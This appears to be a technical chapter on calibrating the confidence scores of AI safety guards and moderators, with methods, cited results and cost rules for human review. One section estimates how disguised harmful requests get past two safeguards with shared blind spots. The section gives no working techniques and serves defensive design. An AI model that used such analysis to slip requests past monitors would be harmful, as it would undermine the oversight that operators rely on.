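Temperature scaling raises the implied error rate by a larger factor at more extreme scores. With T = 1.5, the implied error rate becomes 4.5 times as high at 99%, 10 times as high at 99.9% and more than 20 times as high at 99.99%. The order of the scores stays the same, and no score crosses 50%. Like the base-rate correction, temperature scaling can't change a score of exactly 100%.

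Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, trace the idea of temperature scaling to the statistician David Cox, who used it in 1958 to test whether probabilities were calibrated. Guo and colleagues popularized it for neural networks in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), finding that this simple method was often the most effective. The slopes Le fitted to betting prices work the same way, since a slope of b is a temperature of 1/b.

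Developers usually choose the temperature that gives the best log score on labeled cases the guard wasn't trained on. Fitting only one number carries little risk of overfitting, but Mattei and Loureiro point out that if the guard gets every one of those cases right, the best-fitting temperature is zero, which turns every score into 100%. They suggest not allowing temperatures below 1, or smoothing the fit slightly.

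This exception matters to a developer who tries to correct the most confident scores by fitting a temperature only to predictions made with 99.9% confidence. Even if the guard is perfectly calibrated, there is a 37% chance that 1,000 such predictions contain no mistakes.

### Why one temperature can miss the tail

A temperature fitted to all predictions mostly reflects the less confident ones, because they contain most of the mistakes. Suppose a developer fits a temperature to 9,000 predictions at 90% confidence and 1,000 at 99.9%. The table shows the result for two guards.

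| Actual accuracy at 90% | Actual accuracy at 99.9% | Best-fitting T | 90% becomes | 99.9% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 99.9% | 1.56 | 80.4% | 98.8% |
| 90% | 99% | 1.02 | 89.7% | 99.89% |

The first guard was overconfident only at 90% confidence. Temperature scaling cuts its expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.09 to 0.004, but makes its near-certain scores underconfident, so they now imply about 12 times as many errors as the guard makes. The second guard was overconfident only at 99.9%, and temperature scaling barely changes those scores.

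*Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) found that temperature scaling had a similarly concentrated effect on a model that labels image pixels. It narrowed calibration gaps by 2 to 4 percentage points for mid-range scores but had little effect near 0 and 1, where 90% of the pixels were. The top bin was already well calibrated on average, but it included all scores from 93% up, so the result doesn't show what happened at 99.9%.

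A fitted temperature can also make calibration worse on new data. *ufakzeka-karar* (2026), which describes a Turkish decision model, reports that a fitted temperature raised smoothed ECE from 0.027 to 0.045 on customer-support questions the model hadn't been trained on. The likely reason is that the model was mildly overconfident on the fitting data, so the correction was too strong for questions at a different confidence level.

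### Platt and beta scaling

Platt scaling adds a shift to temperature scaling:

corrected log-odds = a + b × original log-odds

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* notes that temperature scaling is Platt scaling without a shift. The shift matters when the base rate changes. In the earlier example, where the share of harmful messages fell from half to 1 in 1,000, a message scored 99% harmful then had a 9% chance of being harmful, and one scored 99% safe had a 99.999% chance of being safe. Temperature scaling can't make both corrections because no temperature can move 99% below 50%. Platt scaling can make both with a slope of 1 and a shift of −6.9 in the log-odds of harm.

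*Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) shows how much Platt scaling's shift can help. It tested ways to correct the confidence that small language models stated in their answers. For a Llama model on PopQA, a set of factual questions, temperature scaling lowered ECE from 0.568 to 0.302, and Platt scaling lowered it to 0.008. The model was probably wrong most of the time, so its confidence needed to fall below 50%, and temperature scaling can't move a score from above 50% to below it. On another test, where the original ECE was only 0.176, the two methods did about equally well.

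Beta calibration is another standard method, which *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity* (2026) lists alongside temperature scaling, Platt scaling and isotonic regression. It uses three parameters:

corrected log-odds = a × ln(p) − b × ln(1 − p) + c

If *p* is the probability of harm, *a* mainly controls the safe tail and *b* the harmful tail. With *a* = 1, *b* = 2/3 and *c* = 0, a score of 99.9% harmful becomes 99%, while a score of 99.9% safe stays at 99.9%. A developer can therefore correct overconfidence in one tail without making the other underconfident. But fitting each parameter requires failures, and a developer with three failures in the safe tail can't estimate *a* very precisely.

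### Isotonic regression and false certainty

Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score never means a lower probability. It sorts the labeled cases by score, merges neighbors that are out of order, and uses each group's observed frequency as its probability. Given enough data, this can correct a distortion of almost any shape.

In the tail, every prediction that scores above the highest-scoring mistake in the calibration data gets a corrected confidence of exactly 100%. A single mistake at that confidence on new data then makes the log score infinite. These predictions also all get the same value, so the difference between 99.9% and 99.99% is lost.

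A simple remedy is to estimate each group's error rate as (failures + 1)/(n + 2), where n is the number of cases in the group. This is the mean of the Beta posterior with a uniform prior, described earlier. The estimate can't fall below 1/(n + 2), so the maximum confidence depends on how many cases have been observed.

| Cases in the top group, none wrong | Isotonic regression | Smoothed cap | Lowest accuracy not ruled out at 95% confidence |
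|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100% | 99.02% | 97.0% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 99.90% | 99.70% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 99.99% | 99.97% |

*Large-scale probabilistic prediction with and without validity guarantees* (Vovk, Petej and Fedorova, 2015) uses a range instead of a cap. For each new case, the method runs isotonic regression twice, once with the case labeled positive and once with it labeled negative. If the top group holds 1,000 correct predictions and the new case scores above them all, the two runs give 100% and 1,000/1,001, so the range is 99.9% to 100%. If all cases are independent and come from the same distribution, the method guarantees that one end of the range is calibrated, but it doesn't identify which one.

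### Contextual calibration

Contextual calibration needs no labeled examples. The developer gives the guard an input without content, such as a single space, and treats any difference between the probabilities of "safe" and "unsafe" as bias. To remove this bias, the developer divides the odds for every later prediction by the odds for the content-free input.

This correction is risky for a guard that gives an empty prompt a near-certain score. WildGuard rated an empty prompt 99.5% safe, or odds of 199 to 1, so the correction divides every prompt's odds of being safe by 199. A prompt rated 99.9% safe drops from odds of 999 to 1 to about 5 to 1, or 83%. A prompt rated 50% safe becomes 99.5% harmful. The method assumes that an empty prompt should score 50%, but an empty prompt is harmless.

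Liu and colleagues tested the method on WildGuard, and the results fit this calculation. ECE fell to 0.002 and 0.001 on the two benchmarks that contain only harmful prompts, but rose from 0.338 to 0.587 on OpenAI's moderation benchmark. This would happen if the corrected guard labeled nearly everything harmful with high confidence.

### Measured effects on moderators and guards

The benefit of recalibration depends heavily on whether the test data resemble the data used to fit it. Hu fitted one temperature per general-purpose model on half the benchmark and tested it on the other half, repeating this for 20 random splits. ECE fell by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0.

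| Model | Temperature | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.2 | 0.169 | 0.037 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 5.9 | 0.125 | 0.038 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.1 | 0.194 | 0.051 |
| Mistral-7B | 5.7 | 0.198 | 0.035 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.0 | 0.368 | 0.118 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 2.7 | 0.125 | 0.048 |

These temperatures are high enough to remove most near-certain scores. With Gemma's temperature of 6.2, a score of 99.9% becomes 75%. A corrected score of 99% would require original log-odds of 28.5, which implies one error in more than two trillion predictions. The lower scores are appropriate for a model that was wrong on 8.4% of the more confident half of its predictions, but they leave an operator with few or no predictions safe enough to skip review.

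In a harder test, Liu and colleagues fitted each temperature on XSTest and applied it to all the other benchmarks, because a developer may not have labeled data for every kind of traffic. The improvements were much smaller. For prompts, contextual calibration gave the lowest average ECE for four of the six guards, but the largest reduction was only from 0.229 to 0.200. For responses, temperature scaling improved calibration for eight of the nine guards, while contextual calibration worsened it for seven. They suggest that an empty input gives a poor estimate of a guard's bias when the guard has to judge long exchanges. They conclude that no single method fully solves the problem.

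*Guarding the Meaning* (2025) also found that temperature scaling reduced ECE for versions of Llama Guard and ShieldGemma. Training the guards to give paraphrases of a text consistent scores reduced ECE about as much or more, even though that training didn't target calibration.

### Penalizing overconfidence during training

Pham and colleagues trained their guard, UniGuard, on several versions of each safety case, such as a prompt, a conversation and a log of an agent's actions. For each version, they compare the guard's confidence c with r, the average probability that it gives the correct label on the other versions. The penalty is

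0.2 × max(0, c − r − 0.05)² + 0.1 × max(0, r − c − 0.05)²

The loss thus penalizes overconfidence twice as heavily as underconfidence, on the reasoning that an unsure guard can trigger a review. But it does not penalize gaps of up to five percentage points. A guard with 99.9% confidence and an r of 95% receives no penalty, even though the two figures imply error rates that differ by a factor of 50. This makes the loss unsuitable for fixing errors near certainty.

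The penalty worked well on average. Across the three agent-log and policy benchmarks, UniGuard's mean ECE was 0.079 with the penalty and 0.300 without it. Temperature scaling gave 0.185 and contextual calibration gave 0.153. Thermometer, which trains a second model to predict the right temperature, gave 0.103.

Pham and colleagues also tested how useful the scores were for deferring uncertain cases to a person or a stronger model. They used development data to choose a confidence threshold at which the guard would handle at least 80% of cases without deferring. On the same three benchmarks, UniGuard handled 73% to 78% of cases, close to the target, while the version without the penalty handled only 34% to 42%.

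However, UniGuard was less accurate on the cases it decided, with an F1 of 67% to 82%, compared with 80% to 88% for the other version, which kept only the easier cases. Pham and colleagues regard UniGuard's higher share of automatic decisions as an advantage because reviews are expensive. Where misses are very harmful, the version that defers more could be better. Comparing the versions with the same share of cases deferred would show which is better at deferring the cases it would get wrong.

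Neither Hu, Liu and colleagues nor Pham and colleagues measured calibration at 99% or above after the correction. Their lower ECEs are good evidence that typical scores improved, but a developer who wants to rely on a corrected score of 99.9% still has to test it on thousands of new predictions at that level.

### When a score justifies skipping review

If missing a harmful message costs 500 times as much as a human review, and reviewers catch every harmful message, skipping the review saves money only when the chance of harm is below 1/500, or 0.2%. For a message with a 99.9% chance of being safe, the expected cost of skipping the review is 0.001 × 500 = 0.5 reviews, so the operator should skip it. At 99%, the expected cost is 5 reviews, so the operator should review the message. If reviewers catch only 90% of harmful messages, the break-even chance of harm rises to 0.22%.

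Overconfidence in the guard's scores does much more harm than underconfidence. If the guard's score is 99.9% but the true probability is 99%, the operator skips worthwhile reviews and loses the value of 4 reviews per message, or 3.6 million reviews over the 900,000 messages in the running example. If the score is 99% but the true probability is 99.9%, the operator reviews unnecessarily and loses only half a review per message.

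Expected cost rises in proportion to the error rate, so the operator should compare 0.2% with the average estimate of that rate, (failures + 1)/(n + 2), rather than with the 95% upper limit. After 1,000 audited predictions with no failures, the estimate is about 0.1%, and the operator can skip review. With one failure it is about 0.2%, the break-even point, and with two it is about 0.3%, which makes reviewing cheaper. An operator who wants protection against an unlucky sample can use the upper limit instead, but will have to review more predictions.

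Real cost ratios can be very different. *LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, 2026) studied moderation that combines language models with human reviewers. It calculated the cost of a review from reviewers' time and pay, and the cost of a mistake from the business lost when customers leave. A review cost about 0.64 times as much as a mistake. By the rule above, a review is worthwhile only if the model is more than 64% likely to be wrong, so the difference between 99% and 99.9% confidence doesn't affect the decision. Tail calibration matters for harms far more costly than a review, such as help with a serious attack.

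### Two safeguards with the same blind spot

If two safeguards each miss 0.1% of harmful requests and either one can block a request, it is tempting to multiply the rates and conclude that only one harmful request in a million gets through. That is correct only if their errors are independent. In general,

share that both miss = share that the first misses × share of those that the second also misses

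Suppose that 0.05% of harmful requests use a wording that neither safeguard detects, and that each safeguard misses another 0.05% at random. Each still misses about 0.1% of harmful requests, but about 0.05%, or 1 in 2,000, get past both. That is 500 times the rate if their errors were independent. Even if only 0.01% of harmful requests use such a wording, about 1 in 10,000 gets past both.

This can happen even if the safeguards don't have an identical flaw. Suppose each misses 0.01% of ordinary harmful requests but 9% of the most heavily disguised ones, which make up 1% of harmful requests. Each then misses about 0.1% overall. Even if their errors are independent for any given request, both miss about 1 in 12,000 harmful requests, because the disguised ones are hard for both. An attacker who sends only disguised requests gets past both about 0.8% of the time.

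Developers can measure how often two safeguards miss the same request by running the second on requests that the first missed. Suppose the first misses 0.1% of harmful requests. If the second catches all 10 of the missed requests it is tested on, the 95% upper limit on its miss rate for such requests is still 26%, so the combined miss rate could be as high as 0.026%. Confirming a combined miss rate of one in a million would require the second safeguard to catch all of 2,995 requests that the first missed. Finding that many would take about three million harmful requests.

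If the second safeguard checks only requests that the first has flagged, it can reduce false alarms but can't catch anything the first one missed. The two miss rates then add up to about 0.2% if the errors are independent.

### Audits, thresholds and rechecks

**Random audits of the most confident decisions.** An operator can send a small random sample of messages rated at least 99.9% safe to reviewers who don't see the score. At 100 messages a day and two minutes each, this takes a little over three hours of work a day. By the earlier calculations, a tenfold error would probably show up within three days and a twofold error within about three months. An operator who checks the running total every day needs a stricter rule for declaring an error, because each check is another chance for a false alarm. Audits also intrude on privacy, since reviewers have to read messages that are almost all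 harmless.

**Thresholds set on recent harmless traffic.** This method limits false alarms without treating scores as probabilities. Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *ConformalGuard*, applied it to filters for phishing and spam. For each new message, they calculate

(1 + number of harmless calibration messages that score at least as high) / (n + 1)

and flag the message if the result is at or below the target false-alarm rate. For a target of 0.1%, n must be at least 999. The limit holds on average over possible calibration sets. Gao's thresholds give 95% confidence in the particular set used, which for the same target takes 2,995 harmless cases.

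Bista and colleagues aimed for a false-alarm rate of 1%. Claude Sonnet 4 used only 11 distinct scores, so temperature scaling and isotonic regression left its decisions unchanged, and it still flagged 4.0% of harmless messages. A new threshold lowered this to 0.8% but also reduced the share of bad messages caught from 93.8% to 87.5%. For GPT-4o, the share caught fell from 88.7% to 56.4%, which Bista and colleagues consider unacceptable. Averaging three GPT-4o answers per message produced finer scores and raised the share caught to 73.2%, but required three times as much computation.

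They recommend using at least 1,000 examples that someone has confirmed are harmless. Unfiltered traffic isn't good enough for a strict target because, if 1 message in 1,000 is harmful, harmful messages alone could fill the top 0.1% of scores and push the threshold too high. The examples also need to match current traffic. A filter calibrated on harmless email from one source flagged 2.1% of harmless email from another, twice the target. The method doesn't guarantee any limit on the share of harmful messages the filter misses.

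**Rechecking after a model or policy change.** Bista and colleagues advise collecting new harmless examples, scoring them and resetting the threshold after any change to the model or its prompt. This takes staff time as well as computing, because someone has to confirm that the examples are harmless. The safe tail also needs rechecking, because a new guard will give near-certain scores to a different set of messages. The developer can reuse labels for a random sample of messages that both versions rate 99.9% safe, but has to label a new sample of messages that only the new version rates that highly.

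A policy change can make the labels out of date. Suppose a new rule bans previously allowed messages that make up 1 in 500 of those the guard rates 99.9% safe. If the guard was calibrated before, its error rate at that score rises from 0.1% to 0.3%, even though its scores haven't changed. That is above the break-even point of 0.2%, so the operator should review messages with that score until the guard has been retrained and checked. Reviewing 900,000 messages at two minutes each would take 30,000 hours, so a developer has good reason to test the guard against a new policy before it takes effect.
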